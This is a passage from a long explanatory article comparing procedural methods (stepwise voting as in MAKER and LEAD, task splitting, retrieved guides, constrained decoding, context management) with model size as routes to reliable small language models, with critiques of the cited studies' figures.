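At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, so the chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error is only about 34%. With k = 4, that chance rises to about 99%.

Each extra point in the required lead, k, cuts the error rate by a factor of 99 in this example, so a task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of a perfect run. For a 95% chance, k has to be 4 for a million steps and 6 for a billion. In general, k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

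The accuracy of a single step matters much more. The right answer's lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For a 95% chance of completing 1,048,575 steps, the formulas give:

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |

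The strongest case for procedure is that it can make a less accurate model as reliable as a better one at lower cost. When both use the same procedure, a model that is right 90% of the time needs about two and a half times as many calls as one that is right 99% of the time, so it is cheaper if each call costs less than about 40% as much. Without checks on each step, a model with cheaper calls can cost more per completed task. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) found that at 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used almost four times as much energy per completed task as an 8-billion-parameter one.

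When the model's probability p of answering a step correctly is below one half, requiring a larger lead k makes the right answer less likely to win, just as extra votes do in majority voting. If p is 40%, the right answer wins 40% of the time with k = 1, 23% with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10. One such step is enough to spoil a long task, however well the model does on the others.

### The million-step experiment

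The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. According to Cognizant, advanced reasoning models working alone had failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

To choose a model, the developers measured error rates on a random sample of steps, then used these rates with each model's price and output length to estimate the cost of a 95% chance of success. The open models ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, to Kimi K2, with a trillion. Some relatively small models without special training in reasoning erred about as often as more advanced reasoning models. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1-mini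 had by far the lowest expected cost, thousands of dollars below the alternatives. The open gpt-oss-20B, with 20 billion parameters, would have been even cheaper, but the developers used GPT-4.1-mini because its online service was more dependable.

The run used a k of 3, which is enough for a 95% chance of success if each vote is right more than about 99.6% of the time. It therefore took at least 3.1 million model calls. Most steps needed only the first few votes, though one needed 18. The finished solution had no errors.

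The developers also checked whether errors were independent. In two runs of GPT-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But on the step that took 18 votes, two different wrong answers kept winning votes, which shows that errors were not independent at every step.

The experiment shows that cheap models can replace expensive ones on this task, but it is limited evidence for comparing small and large models. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.1-mini, and gpt-oss-20B has well above 10 billion parameters. The experiment did not include a run of the full puzzle on a model small enough to fit on a phone.

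### How much of the solution the prompt supplied

The prompt gave the model the whole method. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. Repeating these two rules solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply them. The software that read the model's outputs also applied a check specific to the puzzle, rejecting any state that did not contain each of the disks from 1 to 20 exactly once.

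So the model never had to plan anything, as Cognizant acknowledges when it describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Splitting the task and voting made that plan work over a million moves. The method in the prompt does not explain the result by itself. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites earlier work in which giving models an explicit strategy for such puzzles barely improved their results.

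### A second puzzle, with a few hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping. The board is a single row with n red checkers at one end, n blue ones at the other and one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The prompt again supplied the best strategy, each call handled one move, and voting continued until one answer led by 3 votes.

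In some cases, single-step voting failed on every attempt at a task thousands of times shorter than MAKER's. The table gives the share of complete solutions, ordered by n. The last column shows results for a modified procedure called LEAD.

| Model | Values of n | Voting on single steps | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11, 12, 13 | 76%, 16%, 0% | 100%, 56%, 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 20%, 100%, 0%, 96%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 80% |
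| Qwen3-235B | 14, 15, 16 | 100%, 94%, 0% | 84%, 96%, 60% |

GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle 96% of the time with n = 16 but never with n = 15. The difference comes from how errors were spread over the steps, not from length. On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. Voting made errors on those few steps almost certain, as the formula predicts.

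LEAD starts with several independent votes on the current step and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the previous one. LEAD discards sequences that contradict moves already made, then votes on what the rest imply for the current step. A model that gets a move wrong when asked for it alone sometimes gets it right as part of a longer sequence.

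This recovery takes many tokens. With n = 13, o4-mini used about 1.5 million tokens per solution with single-step voting and 7 million with LEAD. LEAD also depends on the initial votes disagreeing. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen at n = 16, the votes agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes to 70.

Their comparison left out MAKER's red-flagging, and they doubt that it would catch errors a model makes consistently, but it might have caught some on this puzzle. The most common mistake on the hardest steps was to drop or add a checker in a long block of one colour, which changes the length of the board. MAKER's software checked that every disk was present, and a similar count of checkers would reject these outputs. But someone has to know what to count, and a wrong move that produces a valid board would still pass.

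The hard steps also differed from model to model, so polling several models on each step might get past many of them.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies stepwise voting to office work such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and finding clauses in contracts. The title refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel and colleagues claim to meet that standard with cheap models that are wrong on 5% of steps, while cutting costs by 80%.

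A planning model divides the job into a tree of small actions, each with one correct output. The system runs each action five times, spread over GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Since correct answers may be worded differently, it converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups outputs with similar embeddings. "$5M" and "$5,000,000" can then count as the same answer. If the largest group holds at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise the system adds votes, up to 13.

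The claimed reliability comes mostly from a formula. Patel and colleagues give no test-set size, although observing a rate of 3.4 defects per million would take millions of labelled actions. They state in their appendix that the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which gives the accuracy of a majority vote when errors are independent. For 13 votes and a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1 defect per million, not the reported 3.4, which is the standard's threshold.

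The design also stops collecting votes too early to reach that figure. Four matching votes out of five are enough to settle an action. With independent 5% errors, at least four of the first five votes are wrong about 30 times in a million. If those wrong votes agree, as the formula assumes, the system accepts the wrong answer.

Correlated errors do far more damage. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of votes from different model families. Their formula for correlated votes multiplies this correlation by the single-vote error rate of 5%, which adds 4,000 defects per million. Solved correctly, the formula allows a correlation of only about 0.00005 with 13 votes. They conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 because they solved for the wrong quantity.

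One reported measurement suggests that the errors were not independent and evenly spread. If each vote had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, two or more of five votes should be wrong on about 2.3% of actions, but the system asked for extra votes on about 11%. Some actions may have been much harder than others, or the grouping may have separated correct answers that were worded differently, and either would undermine the calculation.

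In a breakdown of the system's parts, splitting the task left the error rate at 5%, and the whole improvement came from voting. Splitting still matters in this design because it produces answers short enough to compare. Disagreement between the votes may be the most useful part of the design. In one example, a 3–2 vote over whether a security flaw was "Critical" or "High" prompted a human review.

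### Which tasks can be split into checked steps

Both designs need steps that a model gets right more often than it makes any particular mistake. They also need a way to tell whether two outputs are the same, and a state that contains everything the next step requires. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as one case of a general theory of splitting and cross-checking. It calls the match structural because the theory assumes local checks that are always sound, whereas MAKER's votes are only repeated samples.

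*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) gives more practical conditions, which determine when parts of a task can be moved out of the model and into ordinary code. Every object in the task must have a fixed name, and software must be able to list all the objects. The available operations must form a fixed list, and each must either work completely or fail cleanly. A database or a folder of files meets these conditions, but a photograph does not.

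Gowda tested the idea on a program that edits 3D scenes from written requests, using nine models and 88 test cases. Initially, the model had to work out which object the user meant, which operation to use and with what values. In the split version, ordinary code identified the object and the operation wherever the request was unambiguous, and the model supplied the rest. The results for the smallest model, a Qwen2.5-Coder with about half a billion parameters, and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were:

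| Task | Qwen 0.5B, before | Qwen 0.5B, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right object | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Naming an unlabelled object | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All test cases | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

In this equal comparison, the gap shrinks from 62 points to 5, and the ratio of error rates falls from 6.6 to 1.5. Much of the small model's original trouble was with form, since 51 of its 88 outputs contained no readable operation. After the split, all of its outputs contained one.

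The two models score the same at finding objects because code now does it for both. Gowda could not hand the naming of unlabelled objects to code, and there the large model kept its whole lead over the small one, though the test had only nine cases. The method depends on that task, because the code can find an object only if a person has already labelled it. The study covers a single program, so it can't show how many other tasks would split this well.

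The Towers of Hanoi, the task used in MAKER, meets all of these conditions, and for that reason it doesn't need a language model. This is a problem for the case for procedure, because the easier a step is to check exactly, the more likely it is that ordinary code could do it. Stepwise voting is most valuable for steps that require understanding language but have one short correct answer, such as finding the due date on an invoice.

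### Steps that nobody knows in advance

MAKER's developers distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (thinking of one). They say they have shown only execution, and they propose treating planning as another step to vote on. In a preliminary version, some model calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small. This voting replaces exact matching, so the proposals need not be identical.

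The developers tried this with GPT-4.1-mini on multiplication. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model found its own way to divide the work, but multiplication has a well-known method and a single right answer, so it is still an easy test of planning. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split into steps a model can handle.

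Research tasks look much less promising. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) scored models on the intermediate steps of 40 tasks that involve gathering information and then reasoning about it. On the first two steps, which retrieve data, the models scored between 2% and 12% on F1, which combines how much of the right material an answer includes with how much of the answer is right. From the third step on, scores fell almost to zero. At these levels, the answers put to a vote would seldom include a correct one, although an F1 score is not a probability of success.

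*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found that splitting multi-part questions produced large gains in models of up to about 70 billion parameters, because it helped them connect facts. Splitting a question still does not give a model facts it lacks.

If outputs cannot be compared for equality, a model could judge each step instead. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether current models can do this on real work. Human annotators labelled every step of 2,620 agent runs and marked the first mistake in each failed one. The models could not reliably find that mistake, even though the runs were only 20 to 200 steps long.

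## The case for procedure: supplying instructions, roles and output rules

Voting and splitting can only use what a model already produces. If a small model lacks a fact or a method, someone has to supply it, and the prompt is the easiest place to put it. A model may also fail in ways that have little to do with knowledge, such as giving a correct answer in a form that software can't read, losing a password it found ten steps earlier, or repeating a command that keeps failing. Developers have built procedures for each of these.

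### Retrieved instructions

In *Big Reasoning with Small Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025) gave small models short guides to the type of question they were answering. To make the guides, they first used embeddings to group similar questions from a benchmark's training set. GPT-5, a much larger model, then read up to five questions from each group and wrote a guide containing background knowledge and steps for solving that type of problem. A guide to questions about blood thinners, for example, covers how to check what each drug does, review who should not take it, and compare the risks. For each test question, software found the five most similar groups and added their guides to the small model's prompt.

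Thirteen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters answered medical, legal and mathematical exam questions. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, the guides raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points in medicine, 7.9 in law and 5.1 in mathematics. Several models already scored about 90% in mathematics, which left them little room to improve.

The gains were inconsistent for models below 3 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter Llama fell from 30% to 19% in medicine and from 31% to 20% in law. But the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 45% to 60% in medicine, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can use a guide.

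The form of the help also mattered. In medicine, textbook passages raised the accuracy of models with more than 3 billion parameters by only 3.2 points on average, about a third of the gain from the guides. Short guides usually worked better than long ones. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 17.5 points lower with long guides written for high-school readers than with guides that had no set length or style.

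Some of the improvement may come from correctly formatted answers rather than better reasoning. Without guides, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral scored 22% on the law questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that some answers did not count because they were in the wrong format. If the guides also fixed that problem, it would explain part of Mistral's rise to 38%.

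With guides, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat GPT-4o in medicine and law, but the comparison was unequal because GPT-4o had no guides. The Qwen3 models can be compared with each other on equal terms. In medicine, guides raised the 4-billion-parameter base model's score from 64% to 73% and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 73% to 83%. The smaller model with guides matched the larger one without them, but the gap was still about 10 points when both had guides.

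### Instructions for agents

Agents can use similar guides, which developers call skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that the model can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested human-written skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, from 16.0% to 20.1%. But *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports larger relative gains for the smaller models within three companies' ranges.

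Li and colleagues also had three strong agents write their own skills before starting each task. The agents then scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, some put so much effort into writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed incorrect instructions. The original skills therefore seem to help because of the expertise in them, which the agents could not reproduce themselves.

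A stronger model can sometimes provide that expertise. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), skills compiled from a teacher model's successful runs raised other models' pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points. Most of the gain came on tasks the teacher had solved. The skills also improved repeatability on one benchmark, where pass^4 rose in seven of eight comparisons.

### A plan written by a large model

A large model can also write a program that controls the small model as it produces text. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this called DisCIPL, which is meant for requests with strict rules. MIT CSAIL's *New method enables small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* gives the example of writing a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the fourth is "Glasgow", the eighth is "in" and the eleventh is "and".

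The planner, GPT-4o, turns the request into a program. The program runs many copies of the follower, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and each copy writes its own draft. For the Glasgow sentence, the follower generates the first three words and the program inserts "Glasgow" as the fourth. The program then multiplies the draft's weight by the probability the follower gave to "Glasgow" at that point.

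Suppose two drafts have equal weights, and the follower gives "Glasgow" a 2% chance after the first and a 0.01% chance after the second. The first draft now has 200 times the weight of the second. The program regularly replaces drafts that have low weights with copies of those that have high weights, so most of the remaining drafts are ones where the required word fits. This method is called sequential Monte Carlo.

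Grand and colleagues ran DisCIPL with 32 drafts on rule-bound sentences and paragraphs and on a small set of puzzles, such as writing a poem or planning a trip. The table shows how often the output followed all the rules, and the coherence scores another language model gave the sentences.

| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles | Sentence coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% | 9.0 |
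| Llama 1B with DisCIPL | 81% | 88% | 42% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% | 9.1 |
| o1 alone | 95% | 99% | 82% | 7.7 |

DisCIPL scored far higher than its own planner on sentence-writing tasks and came close to o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model. MIT CSAIL reports a cost saving of 80.2% over o1. But DisCIPL's sentences were much less coherent than those from any of the other systems, and on puzzles its answers met the rules only about half as often as o1's.

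Most of the improvement on sentences came from enforcing the rules while the follower was writing. When a program checked the sentences only after they were complete, the success rate was 11%, because the follower rarely wrote a valid one.

The planner's program can also be badly designed. In one task, using more than eight drafts lowered the success rate. The program compared drafts after every word, and those that already contained a required word had low weights because the follower had assigned that word a low probability. The program therefore tended to discard the drafts that were closest to meeting the rules.

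DisCIPL uses code to handle counting and word placement exactly, tasks that language models do badly. It depends on a capable planner, and in these tests the planner also had example programs the researchers had written by hand for other types of task. The experiments did not use a larger model as the follower, so they can't show how much of the gap between small and large models would remain if both worked under the same program.

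### Correct answers in an unusable form

Software that receives a model's answer often needs it in JSON, a text format with named fields. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, counted an answer to a mathematics problem as usable only if it was both correct and valid JSON. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With no instructions about format, the models solved 77% to 85% of the problems but, unsurprisingly, gave no usable answers, because the prompt had not asked for JSON.

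A more informative test used a short prompt that did ask for it. Galeone and colleagues compared this prompt with two remedies. One was constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next token that would break the required format. The other was a system that revises the prompt. The small model answers practice problems, a program marks the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for recurring mistakes and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, the system keeps the version that did best on a separate set of problems. The share of usable answers was:

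| Model | Short prompt | Constrained decoding | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | not tested | 95.2% |

GPT-4o failed completely with the short prompt, so large models can fail this way too. GPT-4o and Gemma wrapped every answer in code-formatting markers, so the program could not read the JSON. The revised prompts included an instruction not to use these markers.

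A few lines of ordinary code could have removed the markers instead. When Galeone and colleagues used a more forgiving program to read the answers to the short prompt, 88.4% of Gemma's and 95.7% of GPT-4o's were correct, slightly more than with the revised prompts. Once all the models had revised prompts, the small ones still failed about 2.6 to 3.3 times as often as GPT-4o, a difference in mathematical accuracy that the zeros had hidden.

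Prompt revision was more useful when the problem was harder to fix in code. On the MATH problems, Llama often wrote fractions and roots in LaTeX, whose backslashes can make JSON invalid. After the reviser told it to write "3/4" and "sqrt(5)" instead, the share of usable answers rose from 8.5% to 39.0%. But the method needs a capable reviser. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku as reviser, Llama's average on GSM8K fell from 84% to 61%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%.

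### Does constrained decoding make answers worse?

Constrained decoding did badly in Galeone and colleagues' tests and made responses 3.6 to 8.2 times slower. It did better in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), which tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying the details of a receipt into JSON. All outputs fitted the required format, and their content became more accurate. With one constrained-decoding program, XGrammar, responses were less than 4% slower.

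With constraints, the 1-billion-parameter Llama's content score rose from 0.771 to 0.986, well above the 3-billion-parameter Llama's unconstrained score of 0.777. The larger model scored 0.991 with constraints. Both constrained scores are so close to the maximum that any remaining difference between the models would be hard to detect.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a case where constrained decoding sharply reduced accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct. Under constrained decoding, 48.0% were correct, although every output was valid JSON in both conditions. Nearly all the new errors were in the meeting length, such as 180 minutes instead of 30, which suggests a problem with that one field more than a general loss of ability.

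The effect of enforcing an output format varies widely, even between models of the same size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for JSON in the prompt instead had a much smaller effect. Developers therefore have to test how enforcing a format affects the particular model they use.

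One way to reduce the harm from requiring JSON is to let the model solve the problem freely and convert its answer afterwards. In a small test of four models, Ray found that this produced correct, usable answers 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% when the requirement applied from the start.

A format constraint can endanger reliability by hiding errors. Software can reject broken JSON and make the model try again, but it will accept a valid calendar entry for a three-hour meeting that should last 30 minutes. In Ray's main set of tests, constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

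Constraints can't supply a missing step either. Chavan asked the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to search the web and then send an email. It only ever requested the search, and the required format accepted this even though one request was missing. The 1-billion-parameter Llama made both requests, and although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", it received full marks.

### Keeping a long record short

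An agent's prompt grows as it works, because the harness adds each command and its result. Eventually, the prompt fills the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. A longer window needs more memory, so this problem is worse on cheap hardware.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a fixed rule for shortening old results. Once the prompt fills half the context window, the rule keeps the four newest results whole and cuts the middle out of older ones, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubles. In one run, this reduced a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness also checks for repetition, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way, and prompts the model to try something else. Neither the rule nor the check needs an extra model call.

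The main tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on 169 software repair tasks. Lewis compared the new rules with a harness that kept the full record and stopped when the window was full:

| Context window, in tokens | Solved with full record | Solved with new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the rules raised the number of tasks the model solved from 43 to 72, recovering about half of what it had lost from 102 by working in that window. They made no difference in the largest window. Three other models also solved more tasks in the smallest window with the same rules, and the largest gain among them was from 22 to 53.

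Part of the gain comes from letting the model keep working. In the smallest window, the runs with the new rules took about twice as many turns in total and three and a half times as long, because the full-record runs often stopped when they ran out of space. Lewis did not test the rules separately, but shortening was probably more important than the check for repetition, because it took effect in 140 of the 169 runs, while the harness responded to repetition in only 31. Each task had only one run per condition, so the experiment can't show whether the rules made results more repeatable.

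These results suggest that context management helps a model that is short of context space but does little for one that already has enough. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a similar finding that capable models did as well with a plain command line as with a more elaborate set of tools.

### One model in three roles

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, combined context management with error correction. They used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent writes code to complete tasks across nine simulated apps. On a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, the uncompressed model had room for a context window of only 12,000 tokens.

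The same model plays three roles, each with a different prompt. The summarizer condenses the middle of a long history but copies login details and earlier results word for word. The agent reads the shortened history and writes the next piece of code. The corrector checks this code against the apps' documentation and the latest error message. It does not see the history, so that it won't repeat the agent's earlier mistakes.

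The share of tasks completed rose from 5.4% to 8.9%, or from 9 to 15 of the 168 tasks. All the completed tasks were in the easiest of three difficulty levels. A compressed version of the model with a longer window improved from 5 tasks to 10.

These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. If the three-role system solved all 9 of the original tasks and 6 new ones, a difference that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it solved 7 new tasks but failed one of the original 9, the probability would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The compressed version also improved, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

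McClendon and colleagues compare the 8.9% with an earlier score of 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder, a 33-billion-parameter model that worked without the three roles. They acknowledge that the difference of three tasks is not statistically significant. In that earlier evaluation, GPT-4o completed 48.8% of the tasks, more than five times as many as the small model with all three roles.

The small model's starting score also seems to depend heavily on the set-up. McClendon and colleagues cite another study, ReMe, in which the same Qwen3 model averaged 15.0% over four attempts per task with no added memory. They attribute the difference between that score and their own to the repeated attempts. But repetition raises pass@4, not the average success rate, so some other difference between the two set-ups must have mattered more than adding the three roles did.

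The most useful part of the study is its count of why tasks failed. GPT-4o assigned each failure of the compressed model one main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Model alone | With three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Login details | 46 | 43 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 |
| Wrong arguments in a request to an app | 29 | 15 |
| Missing or misnamed request | 13 | 17 |
| Repetition | 3 | 2 |
| Everything else | 29 | 27 |

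The clearest improvement was fewer wrong arguments, which the corrector could fix by reading the documentation. Login failures hardly changed, even though the summarizer was supposed to preserve login details. On the hardest tasks, the corrector could add to these failures by inventing login details it could not see. Repetition was rarely the main cause of failure to begin with.

Failures from wrong arguments fell by 14, but the model completed only 5 more tasks. Many tasks probably got past one error and then failed because of another. None of the three roles gave the model a better plan, and planning errors became the most common cause of failure.

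## The case that model size matters most

Voting, checking and better instructions mostly fix slips, such as a stray wrong answer or a reply in the wrong format. People who think model size matters most accept this, but argue that the remaining failures occur because the model lacks something, such as a fact, a workable plan or the accuracy to get through hundreds of steps, and that a larger model is the most dependable way to supply it.

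### Facts the model never stored

Unless a model can look facts up, it has to store every fact it produces in its weights. Researchers measure this storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A common method is to train a model on biographies of invented people, so that it can't have learned the facts elsewhere. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which each person's details, excluding the name, amount to about 47.6 bits. After training, researchers subtract the remaining uncertainty in the model's predictions of those details, add up the results for all the people, and divide by the number of parameters to get the bits stored per parameter.

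*Physics of Language Models* (2024) used controlled datasets to estimate that language models can store 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold the details of about 42,000 invented people. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise it. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at its limit.

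At the lower rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But a model's training text contains far more than that, and mentions many facts only a few times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters.

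Li tested how much models know with 1,311 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year an institution opened or the field of a little-cited computer scientist. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points of accuracy. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

Newer models of the same size did no better on factual knowledge. By one estimate, the capability that developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, which would let a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 match a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on reasoning tests. If factual knowledge followed the same trend, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 15 points a year. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable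 from zero. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill, but a model has to store an arbitrary date because nobody can work it out from other knowledge.

The choice of questions makes the link with size look tighter than it is. Li sorted the questions with six models of increasing size and dropped the roughly 15% that a larger model got wrong and a smaller one got right. Some of these were probably ambiguous, as Li argues, but dropping them also removed evidence against the effect of size. The scoring also measures knowledge more than reliability. It treats "I don't know" the same as an invented answer, even though a small model that abstains is safer to use than one that guesses.

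"Size" here means total parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each word, which reduces the computation they need. Among these models, the total number of parameters predicted factual scores better than the number used per word. Such a model still needs enough memory for all its parameters, so this design doesn't help fit more knowledge onto a phone.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern when they asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. The topics ranged from broad fields to subjects with fewer than 50 publications, and an automated system checked the references against scholarly databases. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

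quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ).

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The other three symbols are constants chosen to fit the data. The formula explains 60% of the variation across all 16 models, and 74% to 94% within single model families. In the steep part of the curve, a Llama model with ten times the parameters scores about 0.22 higher, and ten times as many publications adds about 0.08 to the score. A topic would therefore need several hundred times as many publications to make up for a model ten times smaller.

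Smith and colleagues propose that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep apart, so the facts interfere with each other. In their account, more parameters reduce the interference, and frequent mentions in the training text strengthen a fact's signal. They present this explanation as consistent with the data but not proven by it.

Sampling can't make up for a missing fact. Suppose a model can narrow a university's opening year only to the last 500 years, and each attempt picks one of those years at random. A hundred attempts have an 18% chance of including the right year, and nothing in the answers would distinguish it from the wrong ones. Longer reasoning also adds little. Li compared 30 models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and found that thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The gains were largest on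 moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure ones.

### Facts the model stored but can't recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the original passage up to the key name or date and asking it to supply what came next. They tested recall by asking questions without the passage, in both directions. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

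GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without thinking. With thinking, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

This shows that a procedure can improve factual accuracy without adding any knowledge. It helps small models less, because they store fewer facts to recover. Calderon and colleagues found that scaling up a model mainly increases what it stores and doesn't necessarily improve its recall. They drew their facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so their storage figures would probably be much lower for facts as obscure as Li's.

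### What looking things up can replace

A small model that lacks a fact could get it through retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so that they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. They gave the models five passages per question from collections of various sizes.

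Most of the benefit came from fairly small collections. A collection with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement that Singh and colleagues saw at any size. Even documents already in a model's training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of new ones, which suggests that models can't easily use much of what they were trained on.

Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller models. But to get a multiple-choice question right, a model must score the correct option higher than the wrong ones. On most of the multiple-choice tests, larger models with more training gained more accuracy from retrieval, so giving it to every model would widen the accuracy gap on those tests. None of these models was large by current standards, so the result may not hold at greater sizes.

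In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave small models passages containing the answers to questions they had failed on their own. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still got only 14.6% of these questions right, the 1.5-billion version got 10.0%, and a model with 360 million parameters got none. When given a passage, the 7-billion model also got wrong 42% of the questions it could answer unaided.

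These figures probably overstate the problem. Pandey chose passages by looking for the answer's exact words in a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia. The sample had such a passage for 76% of the questions, which seems too many for all the passages to be relevant. A passage can mention Paris without helping to answer a question whose answer is Paris, and a model that ignores it has not made an error. The scoring also required an exact match, and counting wordy or partly matching answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The models are old, and four of the five were compressed to 4 bits.

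Retrieval can therefore replace some stored knowledge, but the model still has to recognise which passage matters and draw the right conclusion from it.

### Small gains per step, long gains in task length

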